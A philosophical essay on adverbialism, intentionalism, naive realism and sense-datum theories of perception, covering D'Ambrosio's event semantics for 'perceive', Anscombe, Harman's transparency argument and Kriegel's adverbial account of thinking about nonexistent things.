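D'Ambrosio's solution starts with "intensional transitive verbs", such as "seek", and requires neither separate sensings nor special operators. A verb is of this kind if it has at least one of three features, all of which "seek" has. What someone seeks need not exist, and replacing one name for it with another may turn a true report into a false one. These two features are among Chisholm's marks. The third is that John can seek a business partner without seeking anyone in particular. "Touch" has none of these features.

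"John seeks a business partner" can mean that there is a particular person he is after, which is its relational reading. On its notional reading, he wants a partner but has nobody in mind. D'Ambrosio takes his account of notional readings from the philosopher Graeme Forbes, who analyses sentences as descriptions of events. The agent of an event is whoever does it, and its theme is what it is done to. "John found a dog" then becomes:

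∃x(dog(x) ∧ ∃e(finding(e) ∧ Agent(e, John) ∧ Theme(e, x)))

When John finds a dog, there is a dog, and there is a finding whose agent is John and whose theme is that dog. When John seeks a dragon, no dragon can be the theme, because there are no dragons. Forbes therefore leaves the theme out and uses the phrase "a dragon" to classify the search. D'Ambrosio compares running a marathon, where the marathon is what John runs, with running with scissors, where the scissors only help to describe how he runs.

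D'Ambrosio treats "perceive" in the same way. On its notional reading, "Mary perceives a dragon" becomes:

∃e(perceiving(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Char(e, ⟦a dragon⟧))

On the adverbial reading, there is an event of perceiving, Mary is its agent, and the meaning of "a dragon" characterises it. This meaning, written ⟦a dragon⟧, is a generalized quantifier, in this case the set of all sets that contain at least one dragon. The event has no theme, so there is nothing that Mary perceives, including that set. On the relational reading, there is a dragon, and it is the theme of the event.

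D'Ambrosio explains "characterises" by conditions of success. A search for a dog succeeds only if the searcher finds a dog. A notional perceiving of a dragon succeeds only if the perceiver relationally perceives one. More exactly:

Char(e, ⟦a dragon⟧) if and only if, necessarily, every course of events that makes e successful includes a relational perceiving of a dragon.

Under a similar rule, phrases joined by "and" require a relational perceiving for each part. Wednesday's experience now differs from Thursday's, because "a red square and a green circle" and "a red circle and a green square" set different conditions. The inference to sensing something red goes as follows.

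1. "A red square and a green circle" characterises the woman's sensing on Wednesday.
2. So, necessarily, every course of events that makes her sensing successful includes her relationally sensing a red square and her relationally sensing a green circle.
3. So every such course of events includes her relationally sensing a red square.
4. Necessarily, anyone who relationally senses a red square relationally senses a red thing, because every red square is a red thing.
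5. So, necessarily, every course of events that makes her sensing successful includes her relationally sensing a red thing.
6. So "a red thing" characterises her sensing, which means that she notionally senses a red thing.

The fourth step relies on the same fact that the sense-datum theorist does, that red squares are red. But it applies that fact to the squares there would have to be if the experience succeeded, and there need not be any such squares on Wednesday.

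This also solves Dinges's problem. A single long phrase, which describes the red object together with both of its relations, characterises Jane's sensing. Its meaning contains a variable that occurs in both relations:

λP.∃x∃y∃z(red(x) ∧ green(y) ∧ yellow(z) ∧ brighter(x, y) ∧ left-of(x, z) ∧ P(x))

Here λP marks a place for a property, so the formula picks out every property that some such red object has. The variable x helps specify what Jane would have to perceive for her sensing to succeed, and does not stand for anything in her mind.

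One might object that "Char" is still a relation, between an event and a set. D'Ambrosio prefers a version without it, on which Mary is the agent of an "a-dragon-perceiving". This version brings back the hyphens, but they no longer block inferences, because a rule gives the success conditions for each adverb of this form and the derivation works as before.

D'Ambrosio's rule has trouble with impossible objects. Some drawings seem to show a solid triangle whose sides could not really join. If the woman hallucinates such a triangle, no possible course of events would make her experience successful. It is then trivially true that every course of events that would make it successful includes her perceiving an elephant, so the rule implies that she notionally perceives an elephant. To avoid this result, D'Ambrosio would have to allow impossible courses of events or restrict the rule. Intentionalists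 who identify a content with a set of possible situations have the same problem.

D'Ambrosio also argues that the semantics is true of English. He ran three studies, one for each feature of intensional verbs, comparing "sees", "perceives" and "senses" with "search" and "touch". "Perceives" did not differ statistically from "search" on two of the features. It did differ on the third, whether the object must exist, but its average score was much closer to "search" than to "touch". "Senses" behaved like an intensional verb on the same two features but not on existence, and "sees" mostly behaved like "touch".

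These results help him less than he suggests. The evidence is weakest on whether the object must exist, which is the feature that matters most for hallucination. We also couldn't learn what happens when someone hallucinates by studying how people use "perceive". The semantics shows that an adverbial description can be consistent and support the right inferences, which is enough to answer Jackson.

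### Perceiving as a directed activity

D'Ambrosio bases an account of perception itself on the two readings. What he calls adverbial perception is an activity, like searching, that may not reach its goal. The goal is relational perception, in which the perceiver is related to a thing. He compares relational perception to touching something, which begins at an instant and can then continue.

On Monday, when the woman sees the painted square, she perceives both adverbially and relationally, just as a person can both seek something and find it. On Tuesday she perceives adverbially but fails to perceive anything relationally. In an illusion, the two don't match. Someone who mistakes a clump of seaweed for an octopus perceives the seaweed relationally, but her adverbial perceiving would succeed only if she perceived an octopus.

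So Monday's experience and Tuesday's have something fundamental in common, as intentionalists hold. But D'Ambrosio agrees with naive realists in that he defines the success of adverbial perception by relational perception, which he does not analyse further. He also has an answer to Butchvarov that earlier adverbialists lacked, which is that Tuesday's experience, whatever caused it, is directed at a red square because only perceiving a red square would make it successful.

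The comparison with searching is weakest in explaining where the goal comes from. John searches for a dog because he wants to find one, and his wanting is already about dogs. The woman on Tuesday has not set out to perceive a red square. D'Ambrosio says that perceivers play an active part in perceiving but leaves the details for another time. For him, to perceive in a certain way is to have certain success conditions, so he does not explain what gives a state of her brain those conditions. Chisholm found a similar gap in definitions of expectation, which had to specify what would fulfil an expectation without mentioning anything intentional.

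### Whether success conditions are contents

D'Ambrosio claims that his theory eliminates the need for representational contents, but its success conditions do much of what contents do. They distinguish hallucinating a red square from hallucinating a green cat, they may or may not be met, and they support inferences. D'Ambrosio himself writes that his method specifies "accuracy conditions" for complex experiences.

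His claim is most plausible if a content is an entity, such as a proposition, to which an experience relates the perceiver. The version without "Char" has no such entity or relation, but intentionalists need not believe in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a long tradition of treating intentionality as non-relational, and some intentionalists deny that the contents of experience are propositions. On their view, seeking a bottle of Burgundy has a content, but not one that is true or false.

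An experience can be accurate without meeting D'Ambrosio's condition for success. Suppose the woman hallucinates a red square on the wall exactly where there happens to be a real one, which plays no part in her experience. If the content of her experience is that there is a red square on the wall, the experience is accurate. But it does not meet D'Ambrosio's condition, because she does not perceive the square. His success conditions are therefore not the contents that most intentionalists describe. John Searle, however, is an intentionalist who holds that the content of an experience includes the claim that the object itself is causing the experience, and that content would be inaccurate here.

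Content, in the sense of how a state represents things to be, therefore survives in D'Ambrosio's theory. An experience that succeeds only if the perceiver perceives a red square has a standard it can fail to meet, and he specifies that standard by describing what she would have to perceive. He removes the proposition she was supposed to be related to. Many intentionalists explain perceiving a square partly by an accurate representation of it, but he reverses the order and explains the standard by what it would be to perceive a square. David Bourget also thinks that some perceptual verbs are intensional, but he takes the quantifier to be the direct object of perception and concludes that the linguistic evidence favours intentionalism. The same sentences are therefore compatible with either theory.

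### What the other theories have to explain

Jackson's problem counts against adverbialism only if rival theories handle it better. In *The Many-Property Problem is Your Problem, Too* (2021), D'Ambrosio argues that several representational and non-representational theories face it as well, and that adverbialists can adapt a solution that works for those theories. In *The Significance of the Many Property Problem* (2022), Crane and Grzankowski agree that the problem is general but are less hopeful about solving it. They think every theory has to take for granted some "laws of appearance", facts about which experienced properties go together.

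Intentionalists can answer part of Jackson's objection by appealing to the content of experience. On Wednesday the woman's experience represents that there is something red and square and something green and round, which differs from the content of Thursday's experience. Wednesday's content also entails that there is something red, but this doesn't show that her experience represents that there is something red. The same content entails that there is something red and that 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody thinks her experience represents arithmetic.

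A person who has an experience with one content does not automatically have experiences with every content it entails. The same is true of other attitudes. Someone may hope that Henry and Craig both come to a party without hoping that Henry comes, because she would rather have neither than Henry alone. Crane and Grzankowski grant that intentionalists do not need a separate unexplained fact for every pair of experiences, as an adverbialist with fused adverbs does. But intentionalists still have to explain which entailments carry over to experience, and why.

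Naive realists can say that the woman who sees a red square sees a red thing because the square is red. But the square also has a microscopic structure that she does not experience, so naive realists have to explain why only some of its properties appear to her. On the sense-datum theory, sense-data have exactly the properties they appear to have. Crane and Grzankowski reply that sense-datum theorists ensure this by choosing which properties to give sense-data.

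This argument conflates the question of why someone who experiences a thing as red and square must experience it as red with the question of which properties anyone can experience. Sense-datum theorists have a good answer to the first question, even if they have none to the second. In his 2018 paper, Grzankowski himself credited relational theories with explaining such inferences, because any red and round object is a red object. The microscopic structure example shows that this explanation is insufficient for ordinary objects, since a person can see a thing that has a property without experiencing that property.

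D'Ambrosio's rule, like intentionalism, has too many entailments. Whoever relationally perceives a red square perceives a thing that is either red or an elephant. So, by the rule, the woman notionally perceives a thing that is either red or an elephant. D'Ambrosio can accept this report as true but unhelpful, adding nothing to what her experience is like. But then a true report of what she notionally perceives need not describe how she senses, which is what Chisholm introduced "redly" to describe. D'Ambrosio therefore needs a further account of which reports do describe how she senses.

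## Content without inner objects: intentionalism and its rivals

D'Ambrosio treats "perceive" as a verb like "seek", whose object need not exist. G. E. M. Anscombe made a similar comparison in 1965, but her account did not rely on adverbs. She thought philosophers on both sides of the dispute about sense-data had misunderstood the question "What do you see?"

### Anscombe on the objects of sight

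Anscombe's 1965 paper, reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981), begins by discussing the word "object". The word once always meant an object *of* something, such as a desire or a thought, and Anscombe revived this use in the phrase "intentional object". She took "intentional" from intention in action. A man may intend to use the pen in his hand without intending to use Smith's pen, although it is Smith's. He may intend to put a book on the table without intending to put it in any particular spot. And if his pen slips, he does not write what he intended.

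Verbs such as "worship" and "think of" have similar features. The Greeks worshipped Zeus, not their idea of Zeus, even though Zeus did not exist. When people think of Winston Churchill, they think of the man, not their idea of him, and Anscombe saw no reason to analyze the verbs differently when the man or god does not exist.

Anscombe also thought it a mistake to ask what sort of thing an intentional object is. In the grammar-lesson example "John sent Mary a book", John sent a book, but the question of which book has no answer. He did not send a phrase, either. And nobody would conclude that he immediately sent a direct object and, by means of it, indirectly sent a book. She held that philosophers talk the same kind of nonsense when they say that what we immediately see is an impression, though the nonsense is harder to notice in that case.

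Anscombe's other main distinction, between intentional and material objects, comes from a story about a hunter. He aims at what he takes for a stag, but it is his father. The stag, which does not exist, is an intentional object of his aim. He is also aiming at a dark patch against the foliage, which does exist and is his father's hat, with his father's head in it. So his father is the material object of his aim. If he had hallucinated the whole scene and happened to hit his father, his aim would have had no material object.

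The same goes for seeing. On Monday, the red square on the wall is both the intentional and the material object of the woman's sight. On Tuesday, when she hallucinates, there is only an intentional object. According to Anscombe, sense-datum theorists mistake intentional objects for material ones, and so they look for something that is there on Tuesday. She thought the "ordinary language" philosophers who opposed them made the opposite mistake of allowing only material objects, and so insisted that nobody can see what is not there. She answered them with a test for squints, in which a patient is told to move handles until she sees a bird in a nest. The bird and the nest are on separate cards, so there is no bird in a nest to see, but the patient understands the instruction without learning a new sense of "see".

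Anscombe conceded that we use words such as "red" primarily for things and only secondarily for impressions. After taking mescaline, H. H. Price described a pile of leaves on his bedcover that he knew was not there. His description was a good one because we ordinarily use "leaves" for real leaves. In Anscombe's view, to look red is to look the way red things look in normal light to people with normal sight. Chisholm thought we also need a use of "looks red" that doesn't involve this comparison.

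### From objects of sight to accuracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes intentionalism as a generalisation of Anscombe's idea, but she was not quite an intentionalist herself. *Sensation and the Grammar of Life* (2021) presents her as criticising representationalist theories as well as sense-data, and as inquiring into grammar rather than into what exists. Her paper explains how "She sees a red square" can be true on Tuesday. It does not claim that some state of the woman represents a red square, or say what would make such a state accurate.

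That claim came from D. M. Armstrong and George Pitcher, who argued around 1970 that to perceive is to acquire a belief. A belief can be false, so on this theory a perception can be wrong in the same way. But illusions often persist after people learn the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them, and it would be odd to say that she believes both that they are equal and that they are not. Armstrong retreated to calling perception a "potential belief". Most later intentionalists say instead that an experience is a distinct kind of representational state, which is accurate or inaccurate whatever the person believes.

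On Chisholm's view, the woman who knows that a red lamp is shining on a white square senses redly and takes the square to be white. Sensing redly cannot be correct or incorrect, and she is right about the square's color, so she is not in error in any way. For an intentionalist, her experience represents the square as red and is therefore inaccurate, though it does not deceive her. Klaassen holds in *On Gilbert Harman's The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* that an experience has content only if it can itself misrepresent, and not merely lead someone to a wrong belief.

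Intentionalism also appealed to physicalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* sets out an argument about Bertie, who is experiencing a green thing when there is no green physical thing inside or outside his head. It seems to follow that the green thing is not physical. An intentionalist replies that Bertie experiences a green thing only in the sense that the Greeks worshipped Zeus, and that neither the green thing nor Zeus exists. But an adverbialist can escape the argument just as easily by saying that Bertie senses greenly, so intentionalists needed another reason to prefer contents to adverbs. Many found one in what happens when we try to attend to our own experiences.

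### Harman and the tree

In *The intrinsic quality of experience*, Harman (1990) defended functionalism, the view that what makes something a certain mental state is its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. Critics objected that we are aware of intrinsic qualities in our experiences, and that an account in terms of relations leaves these out. Harman replied that they had confused the properties of an experience with the properties of its object.

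In other cases the confusion is obvious. A painting of a unicorn shows something with four legs but has no legs itself. The explorer Ponce de León searched Florida for the Fountain of Youth, which does not exist, but it would be silly to infer that he was searching for something in his mind. As Harman remarked, he already had the idea of the fountain and wanted the fountain itself.

The distinction does not by itself show that we are unaware of our experiences' own qualities. Demircioglu (2020), in *Harman on Mental Paint and the Transparency of Experience*, points out that an artist may use white paint to depict a white unicorn, so that the picture and the unicorn in it have the same colour. Harman therefore needed an observation about experience itself, so he asked readers to consider Eloise, who is looking at a tree.

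1. When Eloise attends to her experience, the colours she finds all seem to belong to the tree and its surroundings.
2. She finds no other feature that seems to belong to the experience itself.
3. So she is not aware of the intrinsic features by which her experience represents the tree.
4. So functionalism, which ignores those features, ignores nothing that she is aware of.

Philosophers call the observation in the first two steps the transparency of experience. Harman contrasts Eloise with someone looking at a painting of a unicorn, who can turn her attention from the unicorn to the pattern of paint on the canvas. Eloise cannot turn hers from the tree to what he calls "the mental paint". She can know that she is having an experience of a tree, but she is aware of the tree by having the experience and does not inspect the experience to learn about the tree. This is much like the difference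 between presenting Salzburg through a content and presenting the content.

Moore noticed transparency in 1903, when he wrote that if we try to attend to the consciousness of blue, "we look through it and see nothing but the blue". Yet he went on to introduce sense-data. Klaassen, following Daniel Stoljar, explains why this was consistent. Transparency is a problem for anyone who holds that the character of an experience depends on something besides its objects, as adverbialists do. Sense-datum theorists hold that the character comes entirely from the objects, so they expect to find nothing else. Harman must therefore argue against them from the fact that the colours seem to be out there on the tree. They can reply that the colours are not where they seem to be, which is roughly what Malebranche thought when he said that the soul projects its sensations onto shapes. Eloise can hardly refute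 this reply by introspection, which reveals at most where the colours seem to be.

The second step is also doubtful. If someone looks at a snow-covered churchyard and takes off her glasses, her experience changes, but the churchyard does not seem to change. A. D. Smith says that she sees it "blurrily", and the adverb seems right. Michael Tye answers that her blurred experience represents less, because it does not specify exactly where the edges of things are. That is a reasonable answer for blur. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman gave another case, in which you press the side of one eyeball and see a line of print twice, without seeing the page as having two such lines on it. An intentionalist could insist that the experience does represent two lines and that you know there is only one, just as you know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. But Boghossian and Velleman say that you cannot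 make the experience represent two lines even if you try. If they are right, an area of colour has split in two without anything in the represented scene doing so, and you seem to be noticing the paint, a feature of the experience itself.

Transparency therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Harman's. When we attend to an experience, most of what we find belongs, or seems to belong, to the things the experience is of, and a theory of experience has to explain why.

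### Why Tye and Jackson changed sides

Two of the main participants in the argument over the many-property problem later became intentionalists. One of them, Tye, was still defending adverbialism in his 1989 book but was arguing for intentionalism by 1992. He later recalled that in the 1980s he had accepted without question that what an experience is like has nothing to do with what it represents, and had expected neurophysiology to explain what experiences are like. He came to consider this a serious mistake. On his new view, phenomenal character *is* a certain kind of representational content, and the red a person is aware of when looking at a ripe tomato belongs to the tomato's surface.

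Transparency gives an adverbialist a reason to move toward intentionalism. "Redly" describes the person's sensing, but if she attends to her sensing and finds only the tomato's red, the adverb seems to attribute the quality to the wrong thing. Tye was already close to intentionalism, because he explained his structured adverbs by how people normally sense when they look at things such as red squares. He could keep the structure and say that it belongs to what the experience represents.

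Frank Jackson, whose objection had badly damaged adverbialism, gave up sense-data too. Klaassen quotes the reason he gave in 2000, his "belated realisation" that the theory "fails to capture the representational nature of perceptual experience". A sense-datum has a colour, but having that colour does not make it accurate or inaccurate about a wall. To explain accuracy, a sense-datum theorist has to add a further claim, for example that sense-data resemble or stand for external things.

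### What the content of a hallucination could be

On Tuesday the woman's experience represents a red square on the wall. Intentionalists disagree about what sort of content this is.

It may be the general content that *there is* a red square on the wall ahead. This content is not about any particular square, so her experience can have it when there is none. It suits intentionalists who accept the common-kind claim, because Monday's experience can have exactly the same content. But a general content does not fully capture Monday's experience. If someone had replaced the painted square overnight with an exact duplicate, the woman would have seen a different square on Monday, but the general content would have been the same.

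A singular content, such as *that square is red*, would mark this difference because it is about one particular square, so there is no such content on Tuesday, when there is no square for "that" to pick out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a compromise that Martin drew from work by Tyler Burge, on which Monday's experience has a singular content as well as the general one it shares with Tuesday's. If the two experiences are just alike, then on this compromise the singular content does not explain what Monday's experience is like. The compromise also allows Tuesday's experience a singular content about the wall, if she really sees the wall and hallucinates something on it.

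Mark Johnston suggested that a person who hallucinates a red square is aware of redness, squareness and their arrangement, although nothing has these properties. This explains how hallucinating a red square differs from hallucinating a green cat even though neither exists, because the two experiences involve different properties. But redness on its own is neither accurate nor inaccurate. To get an accuracy condition, we have to say that the experience attributes redness to something or to some place, which brings back a content of one of the other kinds.

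Chisholm attacked appearances that exist whenever something appears, that have the colours and shapes things appear to have, and that the perceiver is aware of. A general content is not an intermediary of this sort, because it is not red or square, and the woman does not see it or attend to it. She has it as a sentence has a meaning. A singular content is still less of an intermediary, because it concerns the square itself. Johnston's properties are closer to the appearances Chisholm attacked, since the woman is supposed to be aware of them on Tuesday as well as Monday. They are not sense-data, because redness is not a red thing. But if on Monday too she were first aware of the property, and saw the square only by way of it, the property would stand between her and the square. To avoid this, a defender of property contents should say that on Monday she is aware of the square's redness in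 being aware of the square.

### Butchvarov's headache

Butchvarov objected in 1980 that adverbialism leaves out the "object-directness" of perceptual consciousness, which he thought was its most obvious feature. When the woman looks at the wall, she seems to be confronted with a red thing. If her experience consists only of sensing redly, it is hard to see why she should seem to be confronted with anything, since people can be gloomy, for example, without seeming to have a gloomy object in front of them.

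An adverbialist may try to use causes to explain what an experience is of. On this proposal, sensing redly is an experience of a red thing if a red thing causes it or, to cover cases where none does, if red things typically cause experiences of that type. Butchvarov objected that carbon monoxide can give someone a headache without making him conscious of carbon monoxide. His example works against both versions. Suppose the gas typically caused a distinctive headache that nothing else caused. A doctor could then treat the headache as a sign of the gas, but having the headache would still not be an awareness of the gas.

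Chisholm's own causal condition would exclude the gas, because he required that a thing stimulate the sense receptors and that the way a person senses vary with the energy it delivers. But other cases are closer to vision. Without her glasses, a woman may see her watch only as a shiny blur. Anscombe counts this as seeing the watch, because although no part of the watch is a blur, it is shiny and it is over there. But if some quirk in the visual centres of the brain made the watch cause her to see a roughly triangular red blur in a different place, Anscombe thought that she would not be seeing the watch. If so, to be seen, a thing must to some extent fit the way it appears, as well as cause the appearance. An intentionalist can explain this, because the watch may fit or fail to fit a content, whereas a manner of sensing, described only as a manner, is not something the watch could fit.

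One answer open to the adverbialist is to deny that sensing is directed at all. When a person senses redly, she normally takes there to be something red in front of her, and this taking is about a red thing. Perhaps the direction that Butchvarov noticed belongs to the taking, which follows the sensing so quickly that we do not separate the two. This was more or less Chisholm's position. It is least convincing when the woman knows that she is hallucinating, and so takes nothing on the wall to be red. The adverbialist could say that the woman is still inclined to take there to be a red square, but resists the inclination. But the natural explanation of that inclination is that it looks to her as if there is a red square.

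D'Ambrosio answers by building direction into the perceiving, giving it conditions of success. David Papineau's view is more radical. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, he holds that conscious experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to any further objects or properties. An experience does represent things, but the state that does so is, he says, in itself "representationally dumb". The word "red" is similar, since its shape has nothing to do with the colour and it could have meant something else. Mendelovici replies that experiences differ from words because what would make an experience accurate depends partly on what the experience is like, not just on what it goes along with in the environment. This is close to Butchvarov's complaint, and it is plausible for shape. It is hard to believe that an experience exactly like the woman's could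 have represented a circle just because circles usually caused it.

Intentionalists are better placed than adverbialists to *describe* the directedness of experience, since they begin with it. But if an intentionalist says that a brain state represents red because red things normally cause it, Butchvarov can raise the headache example again. The intentionalist will then have to say that causal connections account for what the state represents, and that something else accounts for the person's being conscious. Adverbialists, who were told that causes are not enough, may wonder why they could not give the same reply.

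### Whether content can explain what an experience is like

Phenomenal character raises a related difficulty. The woman can believe, with her eyes shut, that there is a red square on the wall ahead. Her belief has the same general content as her experience, but believing this is nothing like seeing it. So that content alone cannot give an experience its phenomenal character.

The difficulty grows if a content is a proposition and a proposition is an abstract thing that has no colour or location and causes nothing. It is puzzling how a relation to such a thing could make Tuesday's experience vivid. The belief relates her to the same proposition, so the special relation that experience involves must make the difference, and calling it "experiential representation" does not explain how it does so.

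One reply is that propositions only classify experiences. When a man weighs eighty kilograms, we use the number eighty to say how heavy he is, but his relation to that number does not make him heavy. This reply removes the puzzle about abstract things. But the man's weight consists in facts about his body and the Earth, which the number measures. If propositions measure experiences, they must likewise measure something about the woman, and the adverbialist will say that it is the way she senses.

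Intentionalists have tried other replies. Some add qualia to the content, meaning qualities of the experience itself that represent nothing. This gives up the claim that content explains everything about character, and brings back mental paint. Tye instead adds conditions that content must meet to yield an experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Uriah Kriegel takes it as a basic fact that perceptual representation has a phenomenal character. The encyclopedia's defence of this view is that believers in qualia also have to accept, at some point, that some states of mind are conscious and others are not.

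Intentionalism does not explain why there is anything it is like to have a certain brain state, but neither does any other theory of perception. Content might still explain why an experience, given that it is conscious, is like seeing red rather than green. Intentionalists say this is because the experience represents something as red. Whether that is a good answer depends on whether experiences could differ in character without differing in content, which is why the cases of blur and double vision matter so much.

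### Naive realism and the price of hallucination

Naive realists think both sides in this argument concede too much by allowing that Monday's experience could have occurred without the square. If it could have, then having the experience is not enough to put the woman in touch with the square. They hold that in genuine perception the square is part of the experience, and that things look red to the woman because the square's actual redness is present to her. On this view, there is no inner object, and no content is needed to explain what the experience is like. Naive realists can accept that experiences also have contents, as long as those contents do not explain what the experiences are like. They can also accept that the woman's viewpoint, her eyesight and the way she sees the square affect what her experience is like, so blurred vision is no special problem for their view.

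Illusions are manageable too. Bill Brewer considers a piece of white chalk that looks red in unusual light. He says the chalk then has "visually relevant similarities" to ordinary red chalk, because the light coming from it is similar and the visual system handles that light in a similar way. So the white square under the red lamp does look red, and this is a fact about the square in that light. The woman sees the square with the look it has, and we do not have to add that she represents it as red.

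Hallucination is harder for naive realists to explain. Most of them reject the common-kind claim because, on their view, Monday's experience includes the square and Tuesday's does not. This view is called disjunctivism because it says that someone who seems to see a red square *either* sees one *or* merely hallucinates one, and that no more fundamental description covers both cases. Martin, who defends disjunctivism, saw that an opponent could reverse the causal argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the reversed argument in two stages, summarized below.

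1. Given the state of her brain, Tuesday's experience needed nothing outside her in order to occur.
2. Her brain is in the same state on Monday, so whatever kind of event occurred on Tuesday occurs on Monday too.
3. On Tuesday, an event of that kind was enough to make it seem to her that there was a red square on the wall.
4. So it is enough on Monday too, and the presence of the real square explains nothing further about what her experience is like.

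Martin accepts the second step and resists the last. He denies that we can say anything positive about what Tuesday's experience is in itself. She could not know by introspection alone that it differs from seeing a red square, and that is all that makes it seem to her as if there is one. Monday's experience also fits this description, but trivially, because it is a case of seeing a red square. Being indistinguishable from seeing a red square explains how things seem to her only because seeing a red square already does, so the negative description cannot make the real square redundant.

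This account is ingenious and, as far as it goes, consistent, but it leaves almost nothing to say about a vivid experience that the woman could describe at length. It also explains the experience by what she could find out about it, whereas one would expect what Tuesday's experience is like to explain why she cannot tell it from Monday's. Susanna Siegel has raised the case of animals. A dog presumably knows nothing by introspection, so it can never know in that way that it is not seeing a bone. The account would then imply that the dog is always having an experience as of a bone, which is false. Martin can reply that he means what introspection could reveal in principle, whatever the dog's abilities, but this leaves open what there is in the dog for introspection to reveal.

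A few naive realists avoid all this by holding that people who hallucinate are aware of some ordinary thing. They can keep the common-kind claim, but for each hallucination they have to identify the ordinary thing being perceived.

### Lee's sense-data

Intentionalism and naive realism both have difficulty with hallucination, which makes Lee's return to inner objects unsurprising. He notes that the sense-datum theory was among the least popular views on any question in a 2020 survey of philosophers, but he thinks this owes more to sociology than to good philosophy. He argues only that the theory deserves to be a serious option, and does not try to convert intentionalists or naive realists. The standard objections target a version on which sense-data are non-physical things that we perceive, whereas Lee's sense-data are neural states by which we perceive other things. He keeps the claim that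 to have an experience is to be acquainted with private particulars, located in a mental space, which have all the properties they appear to have.

The changes weaken several of the old objections. Chisholm wanted to do without sense-data because they are extra entities, but nobody thinks that neural states are extra entities. The veil of perception is less of a worry if the woman perceives the square itself. Transparency remains a problem, because Lee must say that Eloise is acquainted with the mental paint, and Harman's point was that she can't find any. Lee can answer that she looks for it as she would look for a feature of the tree. On his theory, we do not perceive sense-data, so it would not be surprising if she failed to find them by looking harder.

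This relies heavily on the notion of acquaintance. If being acquainted with a neural state is just being in it, with the state appearing from the inside as it does, little remains of the idea that the woman stands in a relation to an inner object. Lee observes that some adverbialists deny only that we perceive such objects, and that his theory is compatible with theirs. It conflicts only with adverbialists who also deny that an experience presents its subject with any particular thing.

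## Aboutness without a relation: adverbialism extended from perception to thought

People represent things that do not exist when they hallucinate, but also when they think about dragons or search for cities that nobody ever built. Chisholm gave an adverbial account only of sensing, and held that beliefs are irreducibly about things. Uriah Kriegel extends the adverbial account to thought. He is concerned less with avoiding sense-data than with explaining how anyone can think about things that do not exist.

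### Three claims that cannot all be true

Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, sets out three claims, each of which seems true on its own.

1. We can represent things that do not exist.
2. We cannot bear a relation to something that does not exist.
3. Representing something consists, at least in part, in bearing a relation to it.

A person can think of Bigfoot, the forest monster of American legend, even though Bigfoot does not exist. This makes it hard to treat thinking of something as a relation like kicking, which requires a thing to kick. Brentano had seen the difficulty by 1911, when he suggested that thinking of something is only "quasi-relational".

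Someone could deny the first claim by holding that people who seem to be thinking of dragons are not thinking at all. Kriegel finds this incredible, and he points out that the same problem arises for seeming to think, because seeming to think of a wizard differs from seeming to think of a goblin, and there are no wizards or goblins. In *The dispensability of (merely) intentional objects* (2008), he adds that on this view nobody could have a frustrated desire for something that does not exist, so Ponce de León would not have wanted the Fountain of Youth.

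Perhaps the person is thinking of something that does exist, such as an abstract entity or an idea in her own mind. But then she is wrong about what she is thinking of, because she takes Bigfoot to be an animal that walks through forests, and no abstract entity or idea does that. David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so she might instead be thinking of a flesh-and-blood Bigfoot in one of them. Kriegel replies that this is a lot to believe in just to explain a thought. He also objects that we can represent only what we have had some causal contact with, and that nothing in one world affects anything in another.

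The second claim has apparent counterexamples. "Lions are smaller than dragons" seems to relate lions to things that do not exist. Kriegel thinks it means only that if there were dragons, they would be larger than lions. We cannot treat "She is thinking of dragons" this way, because it does not mean that if there were dragons, she would be thinking of them. People also seem to bear relations to the dead, as when a man is taller than his great-grandmother was. Kriegel allows for these by assuming that past people exist in the sense that matters here. He concludes that representing would be the only relation that could hold when one of its terms does not exist, and that this exception would be arbitrary. Philosophers who follow Twardowski in accepting nonexistent objects will not be persuaded, but they have to make the exception.

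### Thinking Bigfoot-wise

Kriegel therefore rejects the third claim. He replaces "She is thinking of Bigfoot" with "She is thinking Bigfoot-wise". The new sentence describes how she thinks, just as "Jim walks slowly" describes how Jim walks without relating him to a further thing called slowness. Kriegel admits that the paraphrase shows only that we can talk about thoughts without implying that their objects exist, and that it proves nothing about the nature of thought. He takes this way of talking seriously because he thinks the other solutions to the problem are worse.

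Kriegel accepts that thinkers are often related to what they think about. When a woman thinks of her mother, he holds, she is related to her mother because she thinks mother-wise and her mother exists. She would still be thinking mother-wise even if, unknown to her, she had never had a mother.

Adverbs also help with other puzzles. A person can think of a parrot without thinking of it as blue-eyed or as brown-eyed, although any parrot she kicks will have eyes of some particular colour. Similarly, she can think Phosphorus-wise without thinking Hesperus-wise, even though she cannot bear a relation to Phosphorus without bearing it to Hesperus, since both are Venus. In an example from John Perry, a shopper is leaving a trail of sugar from a torn bag in his cart. He may believe that the person with the torn bag is making a mess without believing that he himself is. On a traditional view of propositions,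 he would believe the same proposition in both cases, and Perry explained the difference by saying that he would believe it in different *ways*.

An intentionalist can explain most of these cases by saying that the thoughts have different contents. Kriegel replies that if the content of a thought is what the person is thinking about, then someone thinking of a dragon is thinking about an existing abstract thing, a view he has already rejected. If the content is something else, then representing a dragon does not consist in a relation to what the person represents. Kriegel counts this second view as "content adverbialism".

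This definition of adverbialism is so broad that it includes many intentionalists, because they deny that an experience of a red square requires a red square. The three claims therefore give a reason to deny that a thought consists in a relation to its object, but no reason to prefer ways of thinking to contents.

### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Kriegel raises three problems for his proposal, including Jackson's many-property problem. He answers that one by treating thinking red-squarely as a more specific form of thinking squarely.

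Another comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants drink and call "water" is not H₂O. Putnam thought their word refers to this other liquid, even if the speakers are internally identical to us. If thoughts work the same way, what they are about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

Kriegel thinks the third problem is deeper. We do not know what representing Bigfoot-wise is. However closely we examine the printed word "Bigfoot", we find only its shape, and the shape does not make it stand for Bigfoot, since the same marks could name New York City in some future language.

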